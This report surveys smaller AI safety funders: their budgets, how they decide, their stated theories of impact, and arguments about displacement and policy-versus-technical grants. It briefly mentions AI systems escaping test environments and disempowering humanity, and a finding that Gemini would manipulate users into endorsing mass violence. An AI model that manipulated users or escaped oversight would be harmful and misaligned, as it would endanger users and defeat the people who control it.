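# What smaller AI safety funders believe works, and what their grants show

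## Who the smaller funders are and what they disagree about

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Companies, universities and governments employ many of the people who work on it. Many others work in nonprofits, small research groups and campaigns that depend on grants. Trace, a database built by the funding platform Manifund, tracks $3.5bn of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, with grants going back to 2007, according to Manifund's running digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

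In this report, the "smaller" funders are all the philanthropic funders of AI safety except the two largest, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Manifund puts the foundation's AI safety giving for 2026 at $250m, but the foundation has not yet published a list of those grants. Three of the smaller funders have also talked of moving $100m or more this year.

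### From a grant to a lower risk

A theory of impact is a funder's account of the steps by which its money should make the outcome of advanced AI better. Take an invented grant of $300,000 to two researchers who want to build a test for whether an AI model is hiding dangerous abilities. Written as a chain, the theory runs:

$300,000 → eighteen months of research → a working test that AI companies use → a dangerous model held back from release

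Each step can fail. Suppose the funder thinks the research has a 60% chance of producing a working test, companies have a 30% chance of adopting such a test, and an adopted test has a 20% chance of changing a release decision that mattered. The chance that all three steps succeed is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3.6%. A second funder agrees with the other estimates but puts the chance of adoption at 5%, because it thinks companies will ignore unwelcome tests until a law requires them to use one. That lowers the overall chance to 0.6%, so the second funder may well spend its $300,000 on getting the law passed. Anyone comparing the two grant lists would see a technical funder and a political one, and could not tell that they disagree only about how likely companies are to adopt a working test.

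The arithmetic also leaves out other funders. If another foundation would have paid the researchers anyway, the first funder's grant in effect pays for whatever that foundation does with the $300,000 it saved. Displacement, which grantmakers also call "funging", is the extent to which one funder's grant causes another to give less to the same grantee. It gives funders a reason to wait. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share the cost of grants, describes nonprofit funding as a game in which everyone wants to go last, because a donor who lets others pay first has more left for the things only that donor cares about. A funder may therefore give nothing to a group it thinks highly of.

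### How much money they move

The table uses figures as of 1 November 2026 from Manifund, which is also one of the funders listed. It includes Coefficient Giving for scale. "Est." marks an estimate, including any full-year figure projected from part of a year. Targets and ceilings are labeled separately.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
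| Coefficient Giving | Large staffed grantmaker | $409m | $1bn (plan) | Public grant lists for 2025; the 2026 plan covers catastrophic risks generally |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m (target) | The target came from a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m (ceiling) | The ceiling covers all its causes, animal welfare among them |
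| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in the UK and Sweden | No annual figure | $100m (target) | An August 2026 job posting, which put the sum already mobilized above $60m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant process for a few very rich donors | $35m | $64m | Main round only; three themed rounds are pending |
| Lightcone Commons | Cost-sharing platform | $0 | $45m (est.) | First round only |
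| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | $15m (est.) | $25m–40m (est.) | Trace gives the lower figure, private communications the higher |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m (est.) | No published totals for the 2026 calls |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that now makes small grants | $9,516 | $11m (est.) | Ten months of grants, projected to a full year |
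| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | No figure | $10m (est.) | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | Public regranting platform | $6m | $8m (est.) | Ten months of donations, projected to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m (est.) | The 2025 figure is the predecessor's |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Campaigning nonprofit that also makes grants | $7.1m | No figure | Eight grants in 2025 |

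The smaller funders' 2025 figures total about $164m, two fifths of Coefficient's, and their 2026 figures total around $600m. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 figures mostly count money that moved and the 2026 figures mostly count intentions. Two thirds of the $600m is the stated ambition of Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. Such figures can be too low or too high. *Lightcone Commons*, the post that launched the platform, put the expected first round at about $20m, less than half the later forecast. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20m a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that the money seems never to have materialized, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

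The rows also overlap. Moskovitz's fortune is the main source of Coefficient's money, and he is also paying $29m of the $63m that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, with about $5m more set aside for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is paying for the rest of the SFF round and offered Lightcone Commons $10m if others matched it. Coefficient supports BlueDot with a $25.6m grant over three years. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund spent most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic planned to allocate about $10m through a joint call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, and that money could easily appear in both their totals. The comparison therefore still includes a good deal of money from Coefficient's main donor, even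 though it leaves out Coefficient itself.

Little has changed in the published figures since 1 November. Lightcone Commons has decided its first round of grants, which was expected to total $45m. A larger change may come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has now listed on the stock market. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If even a modest part of that reaches AI safety, the ranking above will change. Falling share prices could also change it. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI.

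### Who decides

Funders make decisions in quite different ways, which matters when working out what a funder believes.

When a fund has a single donor, its grants should in principle reflect that donor's beliefs. Tallinn publishes a list of priorities, and Beckers sits on the four-person team of the GTR fund. But a donor can also let others make most of the judgments, as happens in SFF's S-process. SFF asks outside evaluators, called recommenders, to estimate how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant, and software turns their answers into grants. The recommenders work in three separate panels, or tracks, named Main, Freedom and Fairness, and twelve served across them in 2026. SFF's grants therefore reflect what the recommenders valued, within limits that the donors set.

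In a pooled fund, many donors contribute and the staff choose the grants. Astralis has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, so no single donor's opinion explains its grants. AISTOF also takes money from several donors, but it has roughly one full-time staff member, its founder JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock. Its grants probably reflect one person's judgment about as closely as any fund's in this field.

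Longview mainly advises wealthy clients, though it also has some funds of its own. Its staff research grants and recommend them to the clients, who approve or decline them. A completed client grant shows that both the staff and a client supported the project, but when a project has no grant, either may have turned it down.

Regranting platforms spread the decision across more people. A regrantor receives a budget from a donor and makes grants on their own judgment. Manifund's regrantors decide independently, so its total combines grants based on many theories of impact, which may conflict. On Lightcone Commons, a funder can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects directly. When several funders want the same project, the platform splits the cost in proportion to how much each is giving that round. If one donor is giving $10m and another $5m, and both want a project that costs $300,000,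 the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000, even if the second is more enthusiastic about it. The size of a contribution recorded there therefore depends on the donor's budget and is weak evidence of how strongly they believe in the project.

The smaller funders also differ in how they find projects. SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund take general applications, so their grants partly reflect who applied. Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences do not, though some publish occasional calls on set topics. By the figures in the table, these five account for about three quarters of what the smaller funders expect to move in 2026, so most of the money goes to projects their staff looked for or topics they chose. Their portfolios are therefore somewhat better evidence of what they believe, but also depend on whom their staff happen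 to know.

### The four disagreements

The oldest disagreement is over whether to prioritize technical research or policy and advocacy. Technical research aims to make AI systems safe or to measure whether they are. Policy and advocacy covers research on rules for AI, and the lobbying, campaigning and public communication meant to get those rules adopted. Nearly every funder accepts that both have some value, but they disagree about which is the bottleneck now, and so about where the next dollar should go.

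Funders also disagree about whether to enlarge the field or pay the people already in it. Field-building is spending to increase the number or quality of people and organizations working on AI safety, such as courses, fellowships, or BlueDot's grants of up to $200,000 for people changing careers. Direct work is research, policy or campaigning that aims to reduce risk itself. Some grants fit both categories. A doctoral student's stipend pays for research and also trains a researcher, so two people sorting the same grants can classify it differently.

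Funders also disagree about the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A funder can treat them as partners, as the main users of the research it pays for, or as the source of the danger. Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind jointly ran a 2026 call for research on safety among interacting AI systems. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and is looking into funding oversight of those companies.

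Finally, funders disagree about how much goodwill with officials, companies and other donors they will risk by backing confrontational or unconventional grantees. Confrontational grantees publicly oppose AI companies or demand a halt, through protest, litigation, exposure or pressure campaigns. Unconventional grantees may lack the usual credentials, hold odd views or attract controversy without attacking anyone. One grant can involve several of the disagreements. A grant to a group that sues a frontier lab, for example, supports advocacy, direct work, opposition to a lab and a confrontational grantee, and readers can't tell from the grant record which of these the funder had in mind.

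### What spending can reveal

Some gaps between belief and spending have a legal cause. US tax law limits how much lobbying an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), can do, and it imposes a penalty tax on private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying. Donors who want to fund more lobbying generally have to give to another kind of organization, such as a 501(c)(4), without a charitable tax deduction. A foundation's policy grants can therefore lean towards research and education even when its staff think lobbying would achieve more. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, some of the platform's funders can make only charitable grants, while others face no such limit.

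Because funders' grants can differ from their beliefs in this way, it helps to have several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness. Funders' statements are the most direct evidence, but funders write them for applicants, donors and officials, whom they have reasons to please. Theoretical arguments can establish which beliefs would justify a given choice of grants, but not that anybody holds those beliefs.

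Grant records show where money went, but they contain much less information about rejected applicants, private grants and what a funder left for others to pay for. SFF's tracks partly avoid this problem. In the 2025 round, all three panels could evaluate every application that had an approved Speculation Grant, a faster grant that also guarantees entry to the round. Because the panels were choosing from largely the same applicants, differences between their choices are more likely to reflect differences in judgment.

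Financial ties to AI companies can give a funder a motive to go easy on them, but the ties alone don't show that the motive changed a grant. When a grant is publicly disputed, the funder often has to explain its limits, which it seldom does for routine grants. But disputed grants are few, and people notice them because they are unusual. Surveys can show what people in the field think, and evaluations can test whether an approach did what its backers expected, for instance by checking whether graduates of a training program still work on AI safety some years later.

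## What the funders say they believe

The smaller funders mostly explain their reasoning in short documents, such as mission statements, lists of priorities, calls for proposals and job advertisements. A funder usually names a danger and describes the people it wants to pay, but leaves out most of the steps by which paying them would reduce the danger. Readers have to guess at some of those steps, more for some funders than for others.

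### Restrictions and public pressure

Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, has published one of the more concrete lists. Half of it, as Manifund summarizes it, consists of restrictions: off-switches, committees with a veto, speed limits, certification for datacenters, and laws on liability and labeling. The other half consists of things Tallinn would like to see more of, namely AI assistance for human intelligence, AI healthcare technology, "positive moralities", safety specifications for AI, and controls at the level of hardware. For the restrictions, the implied chain is roughly this:

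grant → a workable rule, and people pressing for it → a law → labs that must slow down, or stop when told to

Among the restrictions, liability would give a company a financial reason to hold back a doubtful model, since it would expect to pay for any harm. An off-switch would help only if somebody noticed the danger in time and was willing to use it. Certification would need inspectors who can tell what a datacenter is doing. Much of the list would therefore need technical research as well as policy work before it could be effective, and an off-switch may not be possible without the hardware controls on the constructive side.

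The constructive half of Tallinn's list has its own line of reasoning. In its 2026 call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that AI could "entirely replace the human species" if people aren't careful. One of its themed rounds pays for research on human self-enhancement, especially of intelligence, as an "alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". This research is likely to take a long time, and restrictions on AI could provide that time, so the two halves of the list fit together.

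Tallinn also wants frontier labs to help check one another for security dangers before releasing a model. SFF has announced a prize for starting these "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections. The dangers include leaks from a lab and a model getting out of its test environment. The prize needs the labs' cooperation, which suggests that Tallinn doesn't see them only as opponents.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shares the fear of replacement but spends its grant money on influencing public opinion. The slogan on its home page is now "Fighting for a human future". Its one open grant program, the Digital Media Accelerator, pays people who make online content about AI safety. FLI gives priority to content on what it calls the industry's "race-to-replace", on escalating harms from advanced systems, and on loss of control. Because FLI lists the race separately from loss of control,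 the phrase presumably covers harm that happens while people still control the machines, such as harm to workers whose employers no longer need them.

The theory here is that a grant funds a video, the video worries the public, and the public pushes politicians to limit the companies. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organizations that introduces itself with the line "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." The coalition plans campaigns with "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". Even if the messaging does that, the action may not limit the companies, because public action changes what a lab does only if it wins votes in a legislature or makes the company lose something it values.

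Tallinn and FLI might well support the same law, though Tallinn's list starts with what the law should contain and FLI's program starts with public demand for one. They may differ more on tone. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that helps run SFF's rounds, says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. That rule allows a lot of campaigning, but a campaign designed to turn people against an industry comes closer to breaking it than a paper on liability does.

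### Governments that can test and bargain

In its call on middle powers, the Astralis Foundation says somebody will probably build AI that can automate AI research within a decade. Each generation of systems could then design the next one faster. The foundation warns that people could use these systems to make biological or cyber weapons, that whoever controlled them could hold power nobody else could check, and that misaligned systems (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone.

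Astralis writes that the first such systems will almost certainly come from the United States or China, but that other countries still have some influence over them. Countries such as the UK, Japan and the Netherlands have roles in the chip supply chain, capital, skilled officials and diplomatic standing. A grant might, for example, pay for a study of how the Dutch government could use its country's place in chip manufacturing. If the government adopted the plan and gained a stronger bargaining position, it could ask for safety testing in return for cooperation, or offer to be the neutral inspector of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. This last step is the weak one, because the government may use its leverage to secure access to frontier AI instead of safety. Astralis itself argues that countries will need reliable access to have a relevant economy.

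Astralis isn't entirely consistent about who should have influence over AI. In the call, it says that AI is more likely to be safe if "a wider range of democratic countries" shapes it, but it also supports safety capacity and cooperation in China. *AI Governance Fund Lead*, an earlier Astralis Foundation job advertisement, names Chinese and European regulation together as forces that will shape AI worldwide. The two positions are compatible if Astralis wants democracies to have more say and also thinks that China will matter regardless.

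In the advertisement, Astralis also gives a financial reason for its regional focus. Philanthropic money for AI governance is scarce in Europe and China, and Astralis believes European money is especially useful there because it can go where other funders' money can't. This reason has little to do with where the danger lies, so a funder could choose Europe even if it thought American policy was more important overall.

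The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also worries about unchecked power. In *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026), it calls AI a "force-multiplier for those who wish to control others" and says AI may also let people who already have advantages secure them for good. The Freedom Track therefore looks for uses of AI that make people and institutions more autonomous, and the Fairness Track looks for ways to "empower the disempowered". Astralis would spread power among states, while SFF's two tracks also address power within them. SFF gives the two values separate panels because it thinks each has become associated with one side of politics, so a search for consensus would neglect both. It calls them an "indispensable stepping-stone" to reducing future risks, but doesn't explain how they would help.

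Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs commit part of their wealth to charity, explains its reasoning more fully. In its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the researcher Sammy Martin argues that regulators are gaining the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to do it well. They need tests for the right risks, and results they can compare across models and companies. Otherwise legal mandates produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". Founders Pledge therefore pays outside groups to build tests of whether models manipulate their users. The EU's AI Office, which was due to gain enforcement powers over frontier AI in August 2026, can use the results to act against a company.

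Martin gives one example of a company responding to an unwelcome test without a legal order. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is encouraging for voluntary adoption, but it is only one company's response. Founders Pledge reports that Google is the only major lab whose published safety framework formally tracks persuasion and manipulation, so other labs may respond less readily.

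Founders Pledge adds that good tests are worthless if a later government closes the institutions that use them, so it also pays the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute. In Martin's account, this work serves the same purpose as funding manipulation tests, though the grant list alone might suggest a separate interest in public relations.

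Looking back on 2025, Longview Philanthropy also described US policy advocacy as one of the "underfunded priority areas" it had supported. It said it had helped start work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, features of AI chips that would let someone verify or limit what the chips do. Tallinn's off-switches would probably need such features. Calling an area "underfunded" is partly a judgment about other donors, so Longview could still believe that technical research does more good in total.

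### Scientific gaps, malicious people and the welfare of AI

Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research. In 2026 it launched a funding call with Google DeepMind, the British government research agency ARIA and others for research on large numbers of AI agents that act for different owners. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the partners argue that making each model safe individually is "insufficient". They expect market forces to solve some problems between agents and others to "fall through the gaps". The call funds foundational science to fill those gaps, including realistic test environments.

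A university team might build a simulated market, release agents from several owners into it, and find a failure that nobody would see by testing one agent. The risk then falls if developers change their systems, either by choice or because a regulator makes them. The partners describe the science in much more detail than they describe how it would lead to these changes. Google DeepMind's involvement may make the changes more likely, since it helps pay for the research and is also a natural user of it.

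Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF and Halcyon Futures (a grantmaker that helps people start new organizations) all support the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The fund's other backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. AISI assumes that today's methods for training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient" for future systems. Funders that join the pool probably agree, though they may also want to work with a government institute.

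Macroscopic focuses on different dangers. According to *Macroscopic Ventures*, a topic page on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's main discussion site), the nonprofit wants to reduce existential risks from conflict, for example through cooperative AI. It also wants to prevent catastrophic misuse by "malevolent or fanatical actors", for example through compute governance (rules about who may use large numbers of AI chips) or better information security. A misuse grant might pay for research on protecting a lab's model from theft. If the lab adopted the protection, an extremist group would have one fewer way to get the model.

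Macroscopic and Tallinn see the danger differently, and the difference would matter for grants. In a 2026 job advertisement, Macroscopic lists "fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors" under long-term risks to society, separately from its AI program. In this view, the threat is a type of person whom AI makes more dangerous. A funder who worried only about this threat could be fairly relaxed about rapid progress at a well-guarded lab with decent managers. Tallinn's speed limits would apply to that lab too, because a model could escape the control of people who mean well.

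Schmidt Sciences is even further from Tallinn on this point. Manifund reports that the foundation's wider AI portfolio focuses more on beneficial uses of AI and on accelerating AI capabilities than on safety. Tallinn would pay to slow capabilities down. The foundation can consistently fund both safety and capabilities if it thinks safety research will keep pace, but someone who doubts this would see the two programs as working against each other.

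Funders can also support the same work for different reasons. Macroscopic has funded the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is now Schmidt Sciences' partner in the call on interacting agents. Macroscopic is concerned about conflict severe enough to threaten humanity's future, while the call describes scientific problems that companies have too little reason to solve. A grant record would show only that both funders support research on cooperation between AI systems.

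Macroscopic's work on AI welfare aims to improve the lives of AI systems themselves, if they turn out to have interests, so it doesn't fit a chain that ends in less risk to people. Longview has a private fund for this area, which it calls digital sentience. Under Longview's post, a commenter expected the fund to pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused field-building, without working backwards from what would make the long-term future go well. The fund's manager replied that its goal was a good long-term future, provided AI does not take over, and that broad research and field-building were among the best ways to pursue it. The commenter objected that broad field-building would mostly recruit people to study whether AIs are conscious and how to improve their welfare in the short term, and doubted that the manager could later steer them towards more important questions. The two still agreed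 on the goal and on many of the best projects.

### People, organizations and speed

Several funders say less about any particular danger and more about what the field lacks. EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund, announced in August 2026 that the fund's grants would be "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". It expects much more money to arrive soon, and cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37bn to $100bn a year to what donors intend to give. By then good places to put money would be scarcer than money. EA Funds' chain runs:

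a first grant of $25,000 → a pilot project → a new organization → room for much larger grants → more work that reduces risk

EA Funds argues that the field already has many courses and fellowships for training people, but far fewer ways to start the organizations that would employ them. Good founders are also rare, but the number of people who try depends partly on how much they must risk. Someone who faces months of uncertain fundraising may take a safe job or a PhD place instead. EA Funds accepts that most of its grants will achieve little. Its initial $1m could pay for forty first grants of $25,000, and by its reasoning the money would be well spent even if thirty-nine failed, as long as the fortieth became an organization able to spend several million dollars a year well.

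The argument depends on the forecast of new money, and the launch post quotes a warning from Coefficient Giving that future funding is "far from guaranteed". EA Funds answers that new projects will always start small and need somebody to pay for them. A more basic difficulty is that an organization may be able to spend more money without reducing risk. EA Funds deliberately leaves it largely to applicants to work out how their spending would reduce risk, because it expects open applications to turn up "projects nobody thought to ask for". The fund's official page, *Transformative AI Fund*, welcomes technical research, policy analysis, forecasting, advocacy and training, but not biosecurity or nuclear work that has no connection with AI.

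Halcyon Futures seems to hold a similar theory. It pays for career changes, gives seed grants to nonprofits and invests in companies, often in much larger amounts than the Transformative AI Fund offers. BlueDot Impact focuses more on individuals in its courses and quick grants.

GTR also prioritizes people over set projects. Its managing director, Lisa Beckers, said at the fund's launch that "we need more people working on AI safety". GTR will support individuals and young organizations anywhere and at any career stage, with money and with strategic and operational help. They can work on loss of control, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, concentrated power, international agreements, or the gradual effects of AI on how people develop and behave. This approach implies a belief that capable people will find useful work themselves once they have money and advice. If GTR does believe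 this, its grants will reveal much more about whose judgment it trusts than about which danger it fears most.

In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, a regrantor says they prefer to fund people "doing good things in the wild" over people with good applications. This favors people who can afford to work without a grant, whereas EA Funds wants to reach those who can't.

According to Manifund's summary, AISTOF moves fast to fill time-sensitive gaps, so its stated theory is almost entirely about timing. AISTOF's own website was still a placeholder at the start of November. A fast grant might let a group answer a government consultation that closes in three weeks, when a slower funder would take three months to decide. The group's advice could then change the rule. But the gaps depend on what other funders leave open, so AISTOF's choices should shift whenever theirs do,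 even if its beliefs stay the same.

Manifund also describes its approach in terms of process, saying that everything on the platform is public and that decisions can be made in days. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons, calls the systems it builds "opinionatedly neutral", meaning that people who strongly disagree can still use them to coordinate. Both platforms leave judgments about what works to the people who choose the grants.

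### Positions on the four disagreements

The table classifies the funders' statements, along with public rules and partnerships that show a position. A cell is blank where those statements show no clear position on the question.

| Funder | Technical research or policy | Field-building or direct work | Frontier labs | Confrontational or unconventional grantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn and SFF | Both: legal limits, plus safety specifications and hardware controls | | Restrict them by law, and reward them for inspecting one another | Invites strong advocates of freedom and fairness; excludes calls for violence and inflammatory work |
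| FLI | Mostly public campaigning | Direct work | Opposes their "race-to-replace" | Takes a confrontational line itself |
| Astralis | Mostly policy and international cooperation | Both | Refuses their money; exploring oversight of them | |
| Founders Pledge | Both: technical tests for regulators to use | Direct work | Test them independently | |
| Longview | Both; calls US advocacy underfunded | Both | | Uses private funds for "higher-variance" projects |
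| Macroscopic | Both | | | |
| Schmidt Sciences | Technical research, mostly academic | Direct work | Partner in a joint call | |
| Transformative AI Fund | Both | Both, with new organizations first | | Accepts speculative projects and frequent failure |
| GTR | Both | People first | | |
| Halcyon Futures | | New organizations and career changes | | |
| BlueDot Impact | | New people and new projects | | |
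| AISTOF, Manifund and Lightcone Commons | | | | |

Nine funders take some position on technical research and policy, and six of them support both. It is easy for a funder to support both when it has not said how it would divide its last million dollars. The field-building column separates funders better, because funders that think organizations are scarce will write quite different calls for proposals from those that think tests for regulators are scarce.

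Only five of the fourteen funders take a clear position on the labs, and only SFF and FLI say anything about confrontation. A funder that publicly welcomed protest groups could lose access to officials and companies, and one that publicly refused them could lose donors and applicants who admire such groups. Funders with blank cells may therefore have firm opinions that they choose not to publish.

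### What the statements leave open

EA Funds' launch post and Longview's account of its priorities both ask for donations, and Astralis wrote its advertisement to attract a grantmaker. A funder writing for these purposes has good reason to call its own niche neglected, and most do. Astralis says this about Europe and China, Longview about American advocacy, and EA Funds about very small grants. All three could be right, since the field is young and small, but a funder that needed donors would say much the same if it were wrong.

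Applicants also respond to funders' wording. The regrantor who prefers people to applications also plans to search incoming proposals for "superintelligence risk" and "superintelligence alignment", and expects to read any that contain those terms. Because this plan is public, applicants have a reason to include them. If they do, a portfolio can seem to match the funder's theory more closely than the funded work does.

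Longview reports on its private funds directly to donors, which it says lets it support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Grants for such projects are the most likely to reflect unusual beliefs, but Longview's public description covers them only in general terms.

A funder can describe its aims too broadly to be informative without hiding anything. The nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures says that it supports people helping to build "a future guided by reason and compassion". That description seems to exclude almost no applicants, since it would cover a study of chip security, a protest outside a lab or a campaign against factory farming.

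In the call on interacting agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation excludes methods for making a single agent more cooperative if the researchers test it only alone or with one other agent. It also excludes solutions that need one overseer in charge of every agent, tools whose main purpose is to help humans negotiate, and work on power concentration. SFF specifically requests work on concentrated authority in its Freedom Track, so a proposal excluded from the first call for covering that subject could suit SFF. An exclusion describes the scope of one call and doesn't show everything the funder values. Some of the excluded technical work may have fitted Schmidt Sciences' two other AI safety calls in 2026, on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and on the science of trustworthy AI.

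## Arguments for choosing one kind of grant over another

Funders don't explain many of the steps in their reasoning from a danger to a grant, but donors, advisers and grantmakers have argued about those steps in public, mostly in blog posts. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities.

### When another funder would have paid

Coefficient Giving spends more on AI safety than all the smaller funders combined, so a smaller funder needs some idea of what Coefficient would do without it. The usual calculation is:

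value of a dollar = (1 − d) × value at the grantee + d × value of the other funder's next use

Here d is the displaced share, the part of each dollar that another funder withdraws in response. If a gift of $100,000 leads Coefficient to give $80,000 less, d is 0.8. The logic comes from charity evaluation. *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes how GiveWell rated some grants lower because its money might be crowding out other funders. GiveWell had seen other funders pay for mosquito-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded.

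Suppose a dollar at a popular research group does 10 units of good, Coefficient's next-best use of a dollar does 4, and d is 0.8. Giving the popular group a dollar is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4, or 5.2. A dollar at a neglected group does only 7 units of good, but nobody else would fund that group, so its d is zero and the dollar is worth the full 7. The neglected group is therefore the better grant, even though the funder rates its work lower. With these values, the popular group is the better grant only if its d is below 0.5.

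The result depends as much on the value of the money Coefficient saves (the 4) as on the 0.8. If the funder trusts Coefficient to spend that money almost as well, at 9 units per dollar, the popular group is worth 9.2, far more than the neglected one. Displacement therefore matters most to funders who disagree with Coefficient about where money should go next.

Some grantmakers may never make this calculation. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, says that SFF's recommenders pay too little attention to whether their grants replace money from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give most of their money. According to the post, Good Ventures is in many cases happy for flexible funders to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund. The post attributes the problem partly to SFF's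 software, which doesn't draw attention to the issue, and to a lack of training. If that's right, an SFF grant to a group that Coefficient also supports may show only that a recommender liked the group.

Displacement can also be negative. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. An outside dollar can then allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more, which makes d −1. With the illustrative values above, the outside dollar is worth 2 × 10 − 4, or 16. Policy groups have a further reason to want particular donors, since a right-of-center group gains credibility from right-of-center money and a group working in Brussels from European money. Coefficient says it can typically offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal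 spending on AI safety. It was recruiting donors when it published that estimate, so the range may be too high, but its reasons are specific enough to check for each grantee.

In practice d is often unknown. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient grantmaker in May 2026, warned that a shortage of staff was leaving millions of dollars idle. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been an SFF recommender, replied that he could name five organizations able to absorb another $10m, and asked why they weren't fully funded. The grantmaker listed four reasons why a group that Coefficient likes can still be short of money:

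- The group is trying to diversify its donors.
- It could use more money well, but not as well as Coefficient's next-best grantee.
- It found new uses for money after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reexamine every grantee every few months.
- It is in Coefficient's queue, and nobody has time to look at it.

All four gaps look the same to an outside donor. In the first case, d is zero or negative, and the donor should probably step in. In the last case, Coefficient might have paid a few months later, so the donation mostly gets the group its money sooner. That could still matter a lot to a group about to lose staff.

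Even GiveWell treats its displacement estimates as very uncertain, and says it picks a single figure, such as 20%, because it has to decide on the grant. This uncertainty can easily change which group a funder prefers. In the illustrative case, a funder who estimates d at 0.4 values the popular group at 7.6 and prefers it, while one who estimates d at 0.6 values it at 6.4 and prefers the neglected group.

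The calculation can also fail when two funders apply it to each other. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two hypothetical donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Each would prefer that the other pay, so each has a reason to hide their plans. If both hold back because they expect a high d, the charity gets nothing, and the true d was zero for both.

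GiveWell faced a version of this when a donor revealed a plan to give $1m to the deworming charity SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should raise about $6.3m in all, and the donor wanted it to have more. If GiveWell had acted on the donor's plan, it would have cut its own recommendation by $1m and the gift would have added nothing to SCI's total. If the donor had kept quiet until the end, SCI would have ended up with $7.3m. They agreed on $6.8m, halfway between the two totals, which in effect set d at 0.5.

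GiveWell's general remedy was "splitting," in which a large funder pays what it considers its fair share of a gap and leaves the rest. In notes that Open Philanthropy (2016) published, the economist S. Nageeb Ali called this defensible, partly because the funder needn't negotiate with every small donor. Hoffman, in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, objected that the principled case for splitting assumes donors are very bad at cooperating. Splitting can also only postpone displacement. GiveWell admitted that a gift now might lead Good Ventures to give the same charity less next year, although it thought the link was loose. The cost-sharing on Lightcone Commons is another attempt to solve the problem.

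### A working method and its adoption

The usual argument for funding policy over technical research starts from a simple model in which safety requires a method that works and adoption by the companies that matter. If, for illustration, the probability of a working method is 0.6 and the probability of adoption is 0.2, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12.

Raising the probability of adoption by 0.05 increases the overall probability of success by 0.03, to 0.15, while raising the method's probability of working by the same amount increases it by only 0.01, to 0.13. The gain from improving one step is the size of the improvement times the probability of the other step. If equal improvements to either step cost the same, money should therefore go to the less likely one, which here is adoption, and this favors policy grants.

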